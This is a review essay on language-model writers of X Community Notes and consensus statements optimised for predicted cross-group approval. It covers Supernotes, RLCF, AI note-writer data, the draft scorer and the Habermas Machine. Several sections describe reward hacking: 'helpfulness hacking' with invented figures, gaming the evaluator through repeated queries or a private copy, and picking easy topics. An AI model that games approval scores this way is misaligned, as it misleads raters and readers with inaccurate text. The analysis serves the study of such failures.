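Precision at 1 is closer to what the system has to do. It is the share of posts for which the note with the highest predicted score also had the highest score from real ratings. De and colleagues measured it on 2,000 notes held out of training.

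| Notes on the post | Jury picked the right one | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 50% |
| 3 | 73% | 33% |
| More than 3 | 49% | 25% or less |
| All posts | 70% | 36% |

The overall figure of 70% is 1.94 times what guessing would achieve, but it comes largely from posts with few notes, which different people wrote, often to make different points. The hundred drafts all come from one language model and one prompt, and their content overlaps heavily. The network was also trained on notes by human contributors rather than machine-written ones. So neither metric shows how well the jury ranks the drafts.

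Later predictors do well with the text alone. In *COMMUNITYNOTES*, Xing, Nakov and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict a note's verdict from the wording of the post and the note, using about 105,000 posts. The best English model reached an F1 score of 0.92. (F1 combines the share of the model's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds; the maximum is 1.) The task was easier than the real one because the team dropped all undecided notes, which are most notes on X. About two thirds of the remaining posts had helpful notes, so if the F1 score is for the "helpful" class, a program that called every note helpful would score around 0.8.

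Even so, much of the verdict on a note seems to be predictable without opening its links. This can help a platform screen notes with little effort, but it also means that a writer who optimises against such a predictor can raise a note's predicted score considerably through wording alone.

### What people preferred

De and colleagues then tested Supernotes on 42 adults in the United States, half of whom described themselves as left-leaning and half as right-leaning. Each participant saw 12 posts from a pool of 100, each with its Supernote and its best existing note, unlabeled and in random order. They chose the Supernote 75.2% of the time. On the scale from 0 to 1, they gave the Supernotes an average of 0.76 and the existing notes 0.58. Even when they had rated both notes "helpful", they preferred the Supernote in 68.9% of cases.

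The "best existing note" was the one with the highest score an hour after the post's third note appeared, and the team excluded posts on which any note had already qualified for display. This suits the intended use, but it means that Supernotes were compared only with notes that had not yet qualified. The team also kept only posts on which the simulated jury scored the Supernote above the existing note and above 0.4, the usual threshold on X. The 75.2% win rate therefore covers only posts on which the system had already predicted that the Supernote would win.

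The paper doesn't report results separately for left and right, a strange omission for a system meant to please both. With equal numbers of raters on each side, even if one side had chosen the Supernote every time, the other would have chosen it 50.4% of the time. So neither side as a whole can have preferred the existing notes, although one may have been almost indifferent. A gap between the sides is plausible, since *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) tested a different AI writer on X itself and found that its advantage over human notes was smaller among right-leaning raters.

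A second part of the survey provides a better check on cross-group approval. Participants rated ten polarising notes about US politics, and De and colleagues used these ratings to estimate each person's rater factor and then compute real intercepts for the notes in the experiment. The average intercept was 0.32 for the Supernotes and 0.24 for the existing notes.

Supernotes also scored higher than the competing notes on this measure. But the simulated jury had predicted a score above 0.4 for every Supernote, so their measured scores were on average at least 0.08 lower than predicted. The winner's curse would produce a shortfall like this, but so could the small number of ratings. Each note had only about five from participants, and as Li and Bakker point out, the penalty in the Community Notes model pulls the intercept of a note with few ratings towards zero. The experiment cannot separate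 the two effects, but more ratings of the same Supernotes would help considerably.

Nobody independently checked whether the notes were accurate. Participants did judge them on five qualities, and Supernotes came out ahead on all five, with the largest gaps for important context and good sources. De and colleagues meant one of the five to cover veracity and linked it to the Community Notes tag "Incorrect information". But the statement participants saw was that the note "provides important context", which a false note can easily seem to do. Participants could follow the links, but they probably didn't read many sources closely. The median participant took 25.5 minutes to judge 34 notes, or about 45 seconds per note, including the time spent answering the five questions for most of them.

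### Whether the jury's choice helped

Some of the Supernotes' success may be due to a language model having merged several notes into one tidy text. To find out what the scoring added, De and colleagues showed 20 new participants a Supernote next to a randomly chosen draft for the same post. Participants preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time, where 50% would mean the scoring made no difference.

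This is the most direct evidence of how best-of-n selection by the simulated jury affects real approval, and it is favourable. According to the over-optimisation curves, a selected draft could be worse than a random one once the pool is large enough, but this did not happen with 100 drafts. The team tested only one pool size, so nobody knows whether ten drafts would have done as well or better.

It is less clear that the jury chose better wording. Each draft drew on a subset of the existing notes, so a draft could win because it used better source material. When both texts came from the same notes, participants chose the Supernote 59.1% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 68%. This result also leaves more room for a difference between the political sides. If one side had always chosen the Supernote, the other could have chosen it as little as 23% of the time.

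### From selection to training

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the people behind Supernotes and Community Notes, argues that language models should write notes alongside people, while only people rate them. The human ratings would then be used to train the models, a method called reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF).

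Their sketch follows Supernotes closely. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a draft. A program would combine the predicted ratings into the draft's expected intercept, which would be the reward for training the writing model. Li and colleagues see the wider range of judges as RLCF's main advantage over ordinary RLHF, which usually relies on a small group of paid labellers who say which of two answers they prefer. Predicting individual ratings, rather than the final score, would also let a developer see which side is likely to object to a draft.

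Training can change the text more than selection can, because selection only picks from drafts that the original model wrote. If one draft in 10,000 contains a trick that the jury overrates, only about 1% of pools of 100 drafts will include it, so at most about 1% of winning drafts can contain it. Reinforcement learning can make the trick more frequent until it appears in nearly every note.

Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which models optimised for the score learn to write notes that are persuasive and look neutral but are inaccurate. They say the danger grows as models become more capable, because a stronger model could assemble evidence that looks solid for almost any claim. They also expect a naive version of RLCF to settle quickly into a "safe, bland optimum", a single inoffensive style.

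The two warnings describe rather different texts. For the crime post, helpfulness hacking would produce a confident note with a false 40% figure, while the bland optimum would produce advice to consult official sources. A model can score higher by inventing figures and links if such details raise the predicted ratings and nothing in the inputs reveals that the figures are wrong, but it does better to leave figures out if any figure would upset one side. It might well learn to invent figures on some topics and omit them on others.

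Even a perfect reward model would leave both dangers in place, so the disagreement is about how closely cross-group approval follows accuracy. In support of RLCF, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite a 2024 study in which Matthew Allen and others judged 97% of the notes they examined about COVID-19 and vaccines to be entirely accurate. But that study appeared before X admitted AI writers, so it doesn't show how accurate notes would be once models are trained on the score, which is the situation Goodhart's law concerns. On the other side, the studies that Li and colleagues cite for helpfulness hacking examined flattery, cheating and persuasion by language models in other settings, not in notes.

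### What each remedy would fix

Li and colleagues propose countering blandness by rewarding novelty. The model would get extra reward for notes that are written in an unusual style or take a different angle in their framing or research, with human-written notes as examples. This addresses blandness but makes the problem of false notes worse, because a model can easily produce unfamiliar content by making it up. In the worked example, the accurate note had an intercept of 0.5 and the vague one 0.7. A bonus of 0.25 for unfamiliar content would raise the accurate note to 0.75 and put it first. However, a false note with a predicted score of 0.6 and an equally unfamiliar claim would get 0.85.

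The reward model has the least relevant data for novel notes. There is still a good case for exploring them if real people then rate the results, because those ratings supply the missing data.

Keeping human raters as the final judges deals with a different fault, errors in the prediction. A note that exploits a quirk of the reward model will not appear on X if raters don't find it helpful. Human rating can do little by itself against helpfulness hacking, because that problem involves notes that people approve of. Raters also can't choose a specific, accurate note that the model has stopped writing. A person would have to write it, which is one reason Li and colleagues want to keep human writers. But they worry that people may lose interest once machines have covered most posts.

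Their proposal for AI debate directly addresses the accuracy problem. One model would argue against a note, checking its sources for misrepresentation and looking for counter-evidence, another would defend it, and the rater would decide between them. For the false crime note, the critic could open the police department's report and point out that it contains no figure of 40%, which a rater with 45 seconds to spare could use.

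How well debate works depends heavily on the critic. Li and colleagues concede that the assisting models might make the same errors as the writing models, and the work on ensembles suggests this is more likely if both come from the same base model. Debate also helps less against vague notes, because they contain no false statement for the critic to refute. The critic can point out that a note never answers the post, but raters who liked the note for its caution may not be persuaded. Debate also doesn't change the reward until developers retrain the reward model on the votes of better-informed raters. Until then, the model will keep predicting the votes of uninformed ones.

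Prescreening for diversity mainly saves raters' time. Software would group near-identical notes and show raters a small, varied set, so that they don't have to read the same argument repeatedly. This can help raters see a specific note that they would otherwise miss among many bland ones. But it cannot add variety that the pool lacks, and it does not change how people vote, so the vague crime note would still score higher if raters saw both.

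The most promising idea is source checking, but each paper gives it only a few lines. Li and colleagues mention models that learn to verify sources as they write, and De and colleagues suggest a filter that checks whether the linked pages support a note's claims. Both would judge the text by something other than approval. A checker would make mistakes, and a model trained against it might learn to exploit them. But it would penalize the false 40% before a human rater notices the error, which none of the other proposals does.

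### The state of the evidence from training

No published paper appears to report training a language model with a predicted bridging score as the reward. The bland optimum and helpfulness hacking are therefore still predictions about RLCF, supported by experiments on other kinds of approval. X's rules may discourage outsiders from trying, since they forbid using X's content to train or fine-tune a foundation or frontier model.

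The name has caused some confusion. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) also describes a method called reinforcement learning from community feedback, and it reports an actual training run. But its feedback comes from scientific citations, which can accumulate within a single school of thought, and the method doesn't require opponents to agree. In February 2026, X also introduced a feature in which an AI drafts a note and contributors help revise it. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) quotes Keith Coleman, of the Community Notes team, describing "continuous learning from community feedback" as an aim, but he gave no results.

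CN Grok comes closest to the proposal. It is one of two models inside the Community Writer, the automated note writer run by X's own team. Miller and colleagues describe it as a version of Grok with additional training on Community Notes data, drawing on what people had previously found helpful. The paper does not name the reward or the training method, so CN Grok may have learned by imitating successful notes, by reinforcement learning on a predicted verdict, or in some other way. The paper also does not compare the accuracy of CN Grok's notes before and after training, or check whether predicted and real approval diverged, so even severe over-optimisation could go unnoticed.

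The Community Writer uses predicted approval to select drafts, but the selection is weak. Each of its two models writes up to three drafts per post. A small model called ClaimOpinion, trained to predict raters' tags and a note's eventual status, picks the best. By the best-of-n formula, choosing from three drafts gives a KL divergence of at most 0.43 nats, compared with 3.6 for Supernotes.

The chosen draft then goes to the Helpfulness Rejector, another customised version of Grok, which estimates whether raters will approve the note for display. Unlike the jury in Supernotes, it can search the web and open the links, so it could discover that a report contains no figure of 40%. But it was trained to predict the verdicts of human raters, so it learned to reject false notes to the extent that past raters noticed such errors. Where raters tended to miss them, the most accurate prediction is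 that the note will pass.

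## AI note writers on X

The Community Writer belongs to X, but outside developers can also run automated note writers through a programme that X opened on 1 July 2025. Developers can use X's Grok model or any other, according to The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025). The same human raters score these notes and everyone else's, so the programme has produced a large public record of machine-written text with measured bridging scores.

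The share of notes written by AI has grown fast. In November 2025, Columbia Journalism Review counted eight AI accounts that wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes the public saw each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes the public saw, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

### Who may write, and about which posts

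X requires developers to have an account with AI developer access and to enrol in Community Notes as an AI Note Writer, according to its developer documentation. New writers start in a test mode, in which the public cannot see their notes. Engadget's *X will let AI write Community Notes* describes an automated evaluator, based on contributors' past input, that checks whether these notes stay on topic and whether people would see them as harassment or abuse. A writer that earns access can propose real notes, which are labelled as AI-written. X can withdraw access if raters do not find the notes helpful (Tech Edition, 2025).

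At first, AI writers could access only posts on which enough users had requested a note. For each post, the API supplies view and like counts, and suggestions and source links from the users who requested the note, according to the reference page X's *Community Notes*. X later announced a wider feed for writers whose notes are consistently popular with people who usually disagree. High bridging scores therefore now give a writer more posts to choose from, as well as getting notes displayed.

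AI writers may not rate. Miller and colleagues describe human contributors as the "ultimate authority" over which notes appear.

### The draft evaluator

Before submitting a note, a developer can send the draft to an automated scorer. According to X's reference page, *Evaluate Community Notes*, the developer sends the draft's text and the post's ID and gets back a number called "claim_opinion_score". X does not define the number there or give its range. Li and Bakker identify the scorer as ClaimOpinion, the small model that the Community Writer uses to choose among its drafts. They used it to catch problems such as opinionated phrasing.

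Judging by its name and this use, the ClaimOpinion score seems to reflect whether a draft reads as a factual claim or an opinion. Because ClaimOpinion was also trained to predict a note's eventual status, its score may well correlate with the bridging score. But X does not call it a predicted bridging score, and the two scores could differ on any given note.

A developer who can query any such scorer repeatedly can use it to raise scores as well as to check quality. X permits 90 requests every 15 minutes, or up to 8,640 a day. That is enough to score 100 drafts for each of 86 posts and keep the highest-scoring draft for each, a method called best-of-n selection. A developer could also edit one draft step by step and keep each change that raises the score. For example, the developer could change "4%" to "40%" in the note about crime and see whether the score falls. If it doesn't, the scorer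 misses that kind of error, and a program that keeps whatever scores best can end up selecting notes that contain it, even if nobody was looking for the flaw.

A developer could also save the drafts and their scores and use them to train a private copy of the scorer, which would have no query limit. Gao and colleagues' reward models did barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and one day of queries would yield more examples than that. Query limits also offer only modest protection because X described its evaluator for test notes as open source, and anyone can use X's public ratings to train a predictor of the bridging score itself, as Selvam and colleagues did.

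Li and Bakker used the scorer more mildly, as a check that a finished note had to pass. A pass-or-fail check puts little optimization pressure on the text. If half of all drafts pass, the KL divergence of the passing drafts from all drafts is log 2, or 0.7 nats, compared with 3.6 nats for picking the highest-scoring of a hundred drafts. Little is known about how other developers use the scorer.

### A field test of one writer

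Li and Bakker ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and published its code and prompts. For each post, Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, with instructions to find sources from left, centre and right and to look for signs that the post was a joke. GPT-5-mini then decided whether to write a note. It declined 29.0% of posts because they did not seem misleading and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. For the rest, it wrote a note under instructions to seek approval from people with different viewpoints and to make only claims that the evidence supported.

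The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of those posts. Li and Bakker compared the two sets using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. They used rater factor to class raters as left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning, with cut-offs at −0.15 and 0.15. The table shows the average share of each note's ratings.

| Raters | "Helpful", AI notes | "Helpful", human notes | "Not helpful", AI notes | "Not helpful", human notes |
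|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 18.0% | 28.7% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 28.6% |

All three groups preferred the AI notes, though the gap on the right was about half the gap on the left. Li and Bakker also fitted a model in which the AI notes' advantage varies smoothly with the rater factor f. On the scale from 0 to 1, the advantage is

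0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

The AI notes' lead over the human notes is 0.10 for a rater at −0.5 but only 0.01 for a rater at +0.5, and it disappears at about 0.55. On this curve, raters further to the right would prefer the human notes, although the curve's shape at the extremes depends on the form of the equation. With equal numbers of raters at −0.5 and +0.5, as in the simplified two-group case, the AI notes' intercept would be about 0.06 higher than the human notes'. Their lead on the bridging score is therefore smaller than their popularity with centrists suggests.

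### Same posts, same raters

X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones, which seems to contradict the ratings. Much of this gap comes from timing. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. The median AI note received 22 ratings and the median human note 51, and the scoring model's penalty lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, the display rates were almost equal, at 27.9% for AI notes and 27.0% for human notes. They were also close when Li and Bakker compared notes written within an hour of each other.

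To compare the notes more fairly, Li and Bakker kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, which left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes, or about eight per note. They then reran the Community Notes algorithm. The average intercept was 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human notes. After adjusting for the post, the estimated difference was 0.019, which is statistically significant but small. The difference in display rates, 2.4% against 1.9%, was not significant.

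Li and Bakker also compared the ratings that the same person gave to an AI note and a human note on the same post. The two ratings were the same in 71.0% of these comparisons, the AI note's was higher in 15.8%, and the human note's was higher in 13.2%. The much larger gaps in the table may therefore depend heavily on which people rate which notes. However, reading one note may change how someone judges the next, which could also make the ratings more alike. The gaps remained nearly as large when Li and Bakker kept only posts with both kinds of note, so easier posts don't explain them.

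Raters still rejected AI notes less often than human notes after nearly all these adjustments. Only 1.1% of AI notes ended up with the status "not helpful", compared with 4.1% of human notes. Careful, well-sourced notes would produce this result, but so would notes that avoid saying anything objectionable.

### Seven months of notes from all AI writers

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a June 2026 study by the American think tank R Street Institute, covers the whole programme from September 2025 to March 2026. In that time, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, 7.4% of the total. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes, compared with 8.9% of human notes.

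R Street's most striking figure is that AI notes took 304 ratings per "successful correction" and human notes 908. A successful correction here is any note that X displayed, whether or not it was accurate. The figure is the average number of ratings per note divided by the display rate:

- AI notes: 54.8 / 0.180 = 304
- human notes: 81.3 / 0.0895 = 908

The AI notes look three times as efficient partly because each received a third fewer ratings. They may have received fewer only because they arrived later or because fewer people saw the posts.

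The rest of the advantage comes from the doubled display rate, which may result more from which posts were chosen than from the notes themselves. AI writers worked on posts where users had already asked for a note, while the human total includes large numbers of warnings about cryptocurrency spam. On the posts in Li and Bakker's study, X displayed 18.0% of human notes, twice the human rate that R Street found across the platform. The two samples differ in period and language, so the comparison is rough, but the choice of posts can evidently produce a gap as large as the one R Street reports.

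A less important imbalance is that AI writers labeled the post misleading in every note, while human writers did so in only 82.4% of theirs. R Street attributes the difference to the programming interface, although X's quick-start guide lists "not misleading" as a permitted label. Excluding the human notes that defended a post would raise the human display rate to at most 10.9%, even if X had displayed none of them.

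R Street prefers a measure it calls the verdict success rate, the share of notes rated helpful among those that received a final verdict. AI notes scored 88.8% and human notes 68.5%. The measure reasonably omits notes still waiting for ratings, but it also omits notes that the algorithm held back because their support was too one-sided. By R Street's figures, about 15,500 AI notes, almost half, were held back for this reason. Counting them as failures lowers the AI success rate to 26%. R Street gives no such breakdown for human notes, so the study cannot establish which kind bridges better.

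R Street acknowledges that it could not identify the operators or their models. It also notes that undecided notes may still receive verdicts, and that it could not tell whether raters treat a note differently when they know an AI wrote it. Since X labels the notes as AI-written, the ratings may partly reflect attitudes to AI.

### Accuracy, sources and style

Neither study had fact-checkers assess the notes. In a November 2025 analysis, Columbia Journalism Review reported numerous AI notes that were inaccurate or lacked crucial context. One described a September 2025 event as happening after Donald Trump's presidency had ended, apparently without accounting for his second term. Raters rejected that note, and people on both sides can spot such a mistake immediately. Errors that raters on both sides miss would be more worrying, and finding them requires checking the notes that X displayed.

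The tags that raters attach to notes give some indirect evidence. Li and Bakker compared AI and human notes on the same posts. The first three rows of the table are shares of favourable ratings, and the last four are shares of critical ratings. Ratings of "somewhat helpful" count as both.

| Tag | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
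| Addresses the claim | 69.0% | 68.3% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Missing key points | 38.4% | 39.0% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |

The AI notes did better on sources and tone. The differences in correctness, completeness and whether the note answered the claim were not significant. One would expect this pattern if AI writers had won raters over by presentation. But the AI notes received fewer critical ratings overall, so raters may still have called them incorrect less often.

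The AI notes' advantage in sources is partly real. Li and Bakker looked up the cited websites in Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets for factual reporting on a scale from 0 to 5. The AI notes' sources averaged 3.48 and the human notes' sources 3.21, although the database covered only 58% of the AI notes' links and 38% of the human notes' links. These ratings describe the publisher, so a note that linked to the real police records but wrongly gave the rise in crime as 40% would be rated no lower. Neither Li and Bakker nor R Street checked whether the linked pages supported the notes.

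Adding links does not seem to raise the ratings of AI notes. Human notes with more links received higher ratings, but Li and Bakker found almost no such relationship for AI notes. X requires a link in each note submitted through its programming interface, so R Street's finding that every AI note cited a source is not evidence of diligence.

Some developers make it easier to check how their AI note writers use sources. In *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, Mahadevan publishes a running log of a writer that looks for existing fact-checks, government statistics, congressional records and reporting from major newsrooms. Outsiders could use logs like this to compare notes, including those that raters liked, with their evidence.

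There is even less evidence on vagueness and sameness. The AI notes that Li and Bakker studied averaged 36 words, against 27 for the human notes, and were harder to read and more negative in wording. The negative wording is slight evidence against blandness, since a note written to avoid offending anyone would more likely be mild, but word-based measures of sentiment are crude. Neither study counted specific claims or measured how similar the AI notes were to one another. Similarity matters more now that eight accounts write half of the displayed notes, because a pattern produced by one model or prompt can affect thousands of them.

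AI note writers seem poorly adapted to the score in one respect. They write notes on posts that raters think don't need one, which a system that had learned to maximise approval of its notes would skip. R Street found that 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings on AI notes included the complaint that no note was needed, compared with 42.4% for human notes. In one case, an AI writer correctly explained the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke.

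In *World's First AI Community Note*, the developer nathanpmyoung lists better filtering of bad notes and using feedback from users among his next steps. According to R Street, the first version of his note writer produced too many mediocre or bad notes, and a stronger filter for satire and rhetoric improved it. Such filters save raters' time, but a developer who tunes one only to raise the success rate may also remove posts that are hard to correct but worth correcting.

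### Avoiding controversial topics

Of the posts that Li and Bakker's writer classified as not needing a note, 38.6% later received one from a person. X displayed a human note on 7.8% of them, so raters wanted a correction on at least that share. Among the posts the writer skipped because of insufficient evidence, X displayed a human note on 12.2%.

The posts this writer considered fine were concentrated in politics, social issues, international conflicts and entertainment. Politics was also the largest topic among the posts it wrote about, and its share, between 21% and 25%, was similar among posts that only people had annotated. So the writer did not avoid politics overall, and its prompts contain no instruction to do so.

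Some AI note writers have a reason to avoid politics. In R Street's data, X displayed 15.8% of AI notes about politics and 22.2% of those about celebrities and entertainment. If these rates held, a writer that switched from the first topic to the second would raise its display rate by about 40% without writing better notes. The higher rate could help it qualify for the wider feed, where it would have more easy posts to choose from.

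One possible remedy is to rank notes within topics, so that a note about policing is compared with other notes about policing rather than with notes on uncontroversial subjects. The invented scores below illustrate the difference.

| Note | Bridging score | Average for its topic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police budget | 0.35 | 0.20 | +0.15 |
| Celebrity photograph | 0.45 | 0.40 | +0.05 |

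The celebrity note has the higher raw score, but the police note scores higher relative to its topic. Rewarding AI writers for the relative score would remove most of the gain from changing topics. Using that score to decide which notes to display would be riskier, because X would have to accept more opposition to notes on divisive subjects. That would weaken the protection a bridging score is meant to provide.

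A writer could also get around ranking within topics by picking the easiest posts in each topic, or by wording a note so that software assigns it to a topic with a low average score. Vague notes would also keep their advantage. In the worked example, both notes concern the same post about crime, so the vague one would still rank first.

It is unclear whether AI note writers already choose subjects to raise their scores. Indicator reports that the topics and languages of their notes reflect how their developers set them up, but the developers may simply have chosen subjects that interested them.

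### Feedback on drafts and proposals for AI raters

X uses the term "collaborative notes" for AI drafts that contributors help revise. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), flagging a post prompts an AI model to write a draft, which contributors then rate and give feedback on. At first, only contributors with "top writer" status could start a collaborative note. Keith Coleman told Engadget that X might extend the feedback loop to outside AI writers if it worked well.

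Written feedback can contain information that a score lacks. A contributor who checks the police records can tell the model that they show a rise of 4%, not 40%, while a low score would not identify the error. But contributors can also ask for the removal of an accurate statement they dislike. A model that satisfied every such request would again produce the vague note, this time because of feedback from real people.

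R Street also recommends AI raters, because human ratings are scarce. Several models, trained on past ratings from across the political spectrum, would give initial ratings that count for less than human ones. This would make predicted approval part of the measured score. A developer who had found an error shared by the AI raters could raise a note's bridging score before any person had read it. The lower weight would limit the effect, but under the present rule, exploiting such an error gains the developer nothing unless people also approve of the note.

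## Consensus statements written to predicted endorsement

A consensus statement sets out what people with different opinions can jointly accept, for example on whether to lower the voting age. Fact-checkers can compare a Community Note with the evidence because it corrects a factual claim, but there is often no record to check a consensus statement against. Its value depends largely on whether it commits the group to anything, so the main worry is that a statement will win approval by saying little. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a well-documented series of systems that write consensus statements to achieve a high predicted endorsement score.

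### Predicting each member's agreement

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom and put them into 746 small groups. Each person wrote a short opinion on a political question. A language model with 70 billion parameters then drafted 16 statements from the group's opinions. A reward model read one member's opinion alongside one draft and estimated how far that member would agree with it. A formula from welfare economics combined the members' estimates, and the group saw the draft with the highest result:

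W = [ (1/n) Σ u_i^(1−α) ]^(1/(1−α))

Here u_i is the predicted agreement of member i, n is the number of members, and α sets how much the formula favours the least satisfied members. At α = 0 the formula gives the plain average. It approaches the geometric mean as α approaches 1, and the lowest predicted agreement as α grows without limit. In the invented example below, one member of a group of five dislikes a specific proposal.

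| Draft | Four members | Fifth member | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 1.0 each | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Vague | 0.8 each | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The specific draft ranks first under the average, but the vague one ranks first under the other two rules, much as taking the minimum helped the vague note about the police budget.

The main system used the average. Participants preferred its statements to those of models that worked from a prompt alone more than 70% of the time, and to the best human-written opinion more than 65% of the time. The system also beat the same trained model without the ranking step, so selecting by predicted agreement raised real agreement. Choosing the best of 16 drafts amounts to about 1.8 nats of optimisation, half as much as in Supernotes.

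In a separate test, the choice of formula did not reliably change average or lowest agreement. The reversal in the table may be rare in practice, because one model writing 16 drafts from the same opinions may seldom produce both a bold statement and a safe one.

In an example that Bakker and colleagues chose at random from divisive questions, three people discussed lowering speed limits. One favoured it, one wanted lower limits in built-up areas along with better enforcement, and one thought the current limits were mostly fine. The consensus statement says that current limits are appropriate, that enforcement should be stricter in places such as school areas, and that people need more education about the effects of speeding. It makes specific proposals, but it drops the lower limits that two of the three wanted in some form, and the call for education is a harmless addition that none of them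 had proposed.

### The Habermas Machine

The successor system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five. The reward model now predicts how each member would rank the 16 drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The system repeats this to produce several statements, which the members rank themselves. They then write criticisms of the top-ranked statement, the system drafts revisions, and the members vote again. A wrong prediction can keep a good draft from reaching the members, but they choose among the statements they are shown.

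The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares drafts in pairs by counting how many members prefer each. A draft that beats every other draft wins overall. Near-identical drafts don't split the vote, which is useful when a language model writes many similar ones.

The Schulze method lets a majority decide instead of computing a bridging score. Three members of a group of five can secure their favourite draft even if the other two rank it last. In the example above, the specific draft would win by four votes to one. The machine's voting rule therefore protects dissenters less than a bridging score would, but it also creates less incentive to write vague statements.

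To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators were not professionals, but they received training and earned a bonus for each statement their group preferred. Neither the mediators' nor the machine's statements went through the criticism stage. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and also endorsed it more strongly. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but the difference in endorsement remained after the team adjusted for length.

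Criticism improved the statements further. Members chose the revised version over the original in 64% to 68% of cases. They might have favoured it simply because they had worked on it, so the team ran another experiment in which only some of the later statements drew on the criticisms. Members ranked those statements higher.

The process also changed opinions. Group members converged, with the gap between the majority and minority shares on an issue widening by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, unanimity rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such change. A misleading statement that won approval might therefore both misreport what a group thinks and lead members to adopt it as their own view.

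### Minority views

About 77% of the discussions in the main experiments began with some disagreement. To see whose views the statements reflected, Tessler and colleagues converted each text into a list of numbers and measured its position on a line running from "agree" to "disagree". They estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in each group statement. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

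Minority views received extra weight after members criticised the first statement, so the criticism stage probably protected minorities more than the voting rule did. Opinions still moved mostly towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Outside raters saw no difference between the machine and the human mediators in whether they included the minority view.

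The measure of position placed almost all the group statements (96%) within the range of their members' opinions, where a good compromise would fall. But it would probably place a vague statement that takes no position near the middle too, so a score in that range cannot distinguish a compromise from an evasion.

### Whether the winning statements were vaguer

The best direct evidence is reassuring. Tessler and colleagues asked 155 people outside the groups to judge the statements, and these raters found the machine's clearer and more informative than the human mediators'. The machine's statements were also longer, which may have helped. Because the human mediators were also writing to win approval, the comparison shows that the machine did no worse under similar incentives, but not whether selecting for predicted endorsement made the text vaguer. To test that, outside raters could compare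 winning and losing drafts from the same set of 16.

An experiment by Bakker and colleagues gives indirect evidence that the earlier system's statements had real content. When they secretly left some members' opinions out of the model's input, those members were more likely to dissent from the resulting statement. If the statements were pure platitudes, leaving out a member's opinion should not have affected whether that member agreed.

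Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, offer a way to measure vagueness in proposals. They take a proposal and a set of concrete cases, and ask a varied panel whether the proposal permits or prohibits each case. If x̄ is the average judgement, from 0 for "prohibits" to 1 for "permits", the ambiguity for that case is

4x̄(1 − x̄)

and the proposal's score is the average over all cases. Suppose the case is a 5% cut to a city's police budget. If everyone on the panel agrees that "Do not cut the police budget" prohibits it, the ambiguity is 0. If the panel splits evenly over whether "Keep our city safe at a reasonable cost" permits it, the ambiguity is 1.

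Dong and colleagues found that ambiguous statements did not win broader support in two large public discussions, though they had expected them to. Ambiguity seemed to soften strong agreement without winning over opponents. If ambiguity and approval are also unrelated among the drafts, selecting for predicted approval will not systematically favor the most ambiguous ones. But the measurements are preliminary. Language models stood in for the human panel, and their scores had matched human scores well in a single subject area. Selecting from a large pool of machine-written drafts could also turn up kinds of ambiguity that are rare in public discussions.

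*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, warns that optimising endorsement in large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". The essay calls the machine's voting method "our" method, so its writers apparently include people who built it.

How bland a consensus statement becomes depends on the scoring formula as well as the size of the group. If each person has an independent 5% chance of objecting to a specific clause, and any objection can veto it, the clause survives with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 77% for five people but only 0.6% for a hundred. Under a majority rule, the same clause would almost certainly survive in both groups.

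The essay proposes dividing large groups. A thousand people could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table, then within clusters of ten tables, then among the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every level and see where a specific proposal disappeared. However, the text would be selected for endorsement three times instead of once, and each round could remove whatever someone disliked.

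### Criticism and replies

*Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the blog of the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, calls the findings statistically sound but objects on other grounds, arguing that AI should support deliberation in ways that strengthen its human and relational side. The Knight essay accepts much of this. It acknowledges that group members, who never talk to each other, may miss out on trust and empathy. It treats how that loss affects the quality of the final proposal as an open empirical question.

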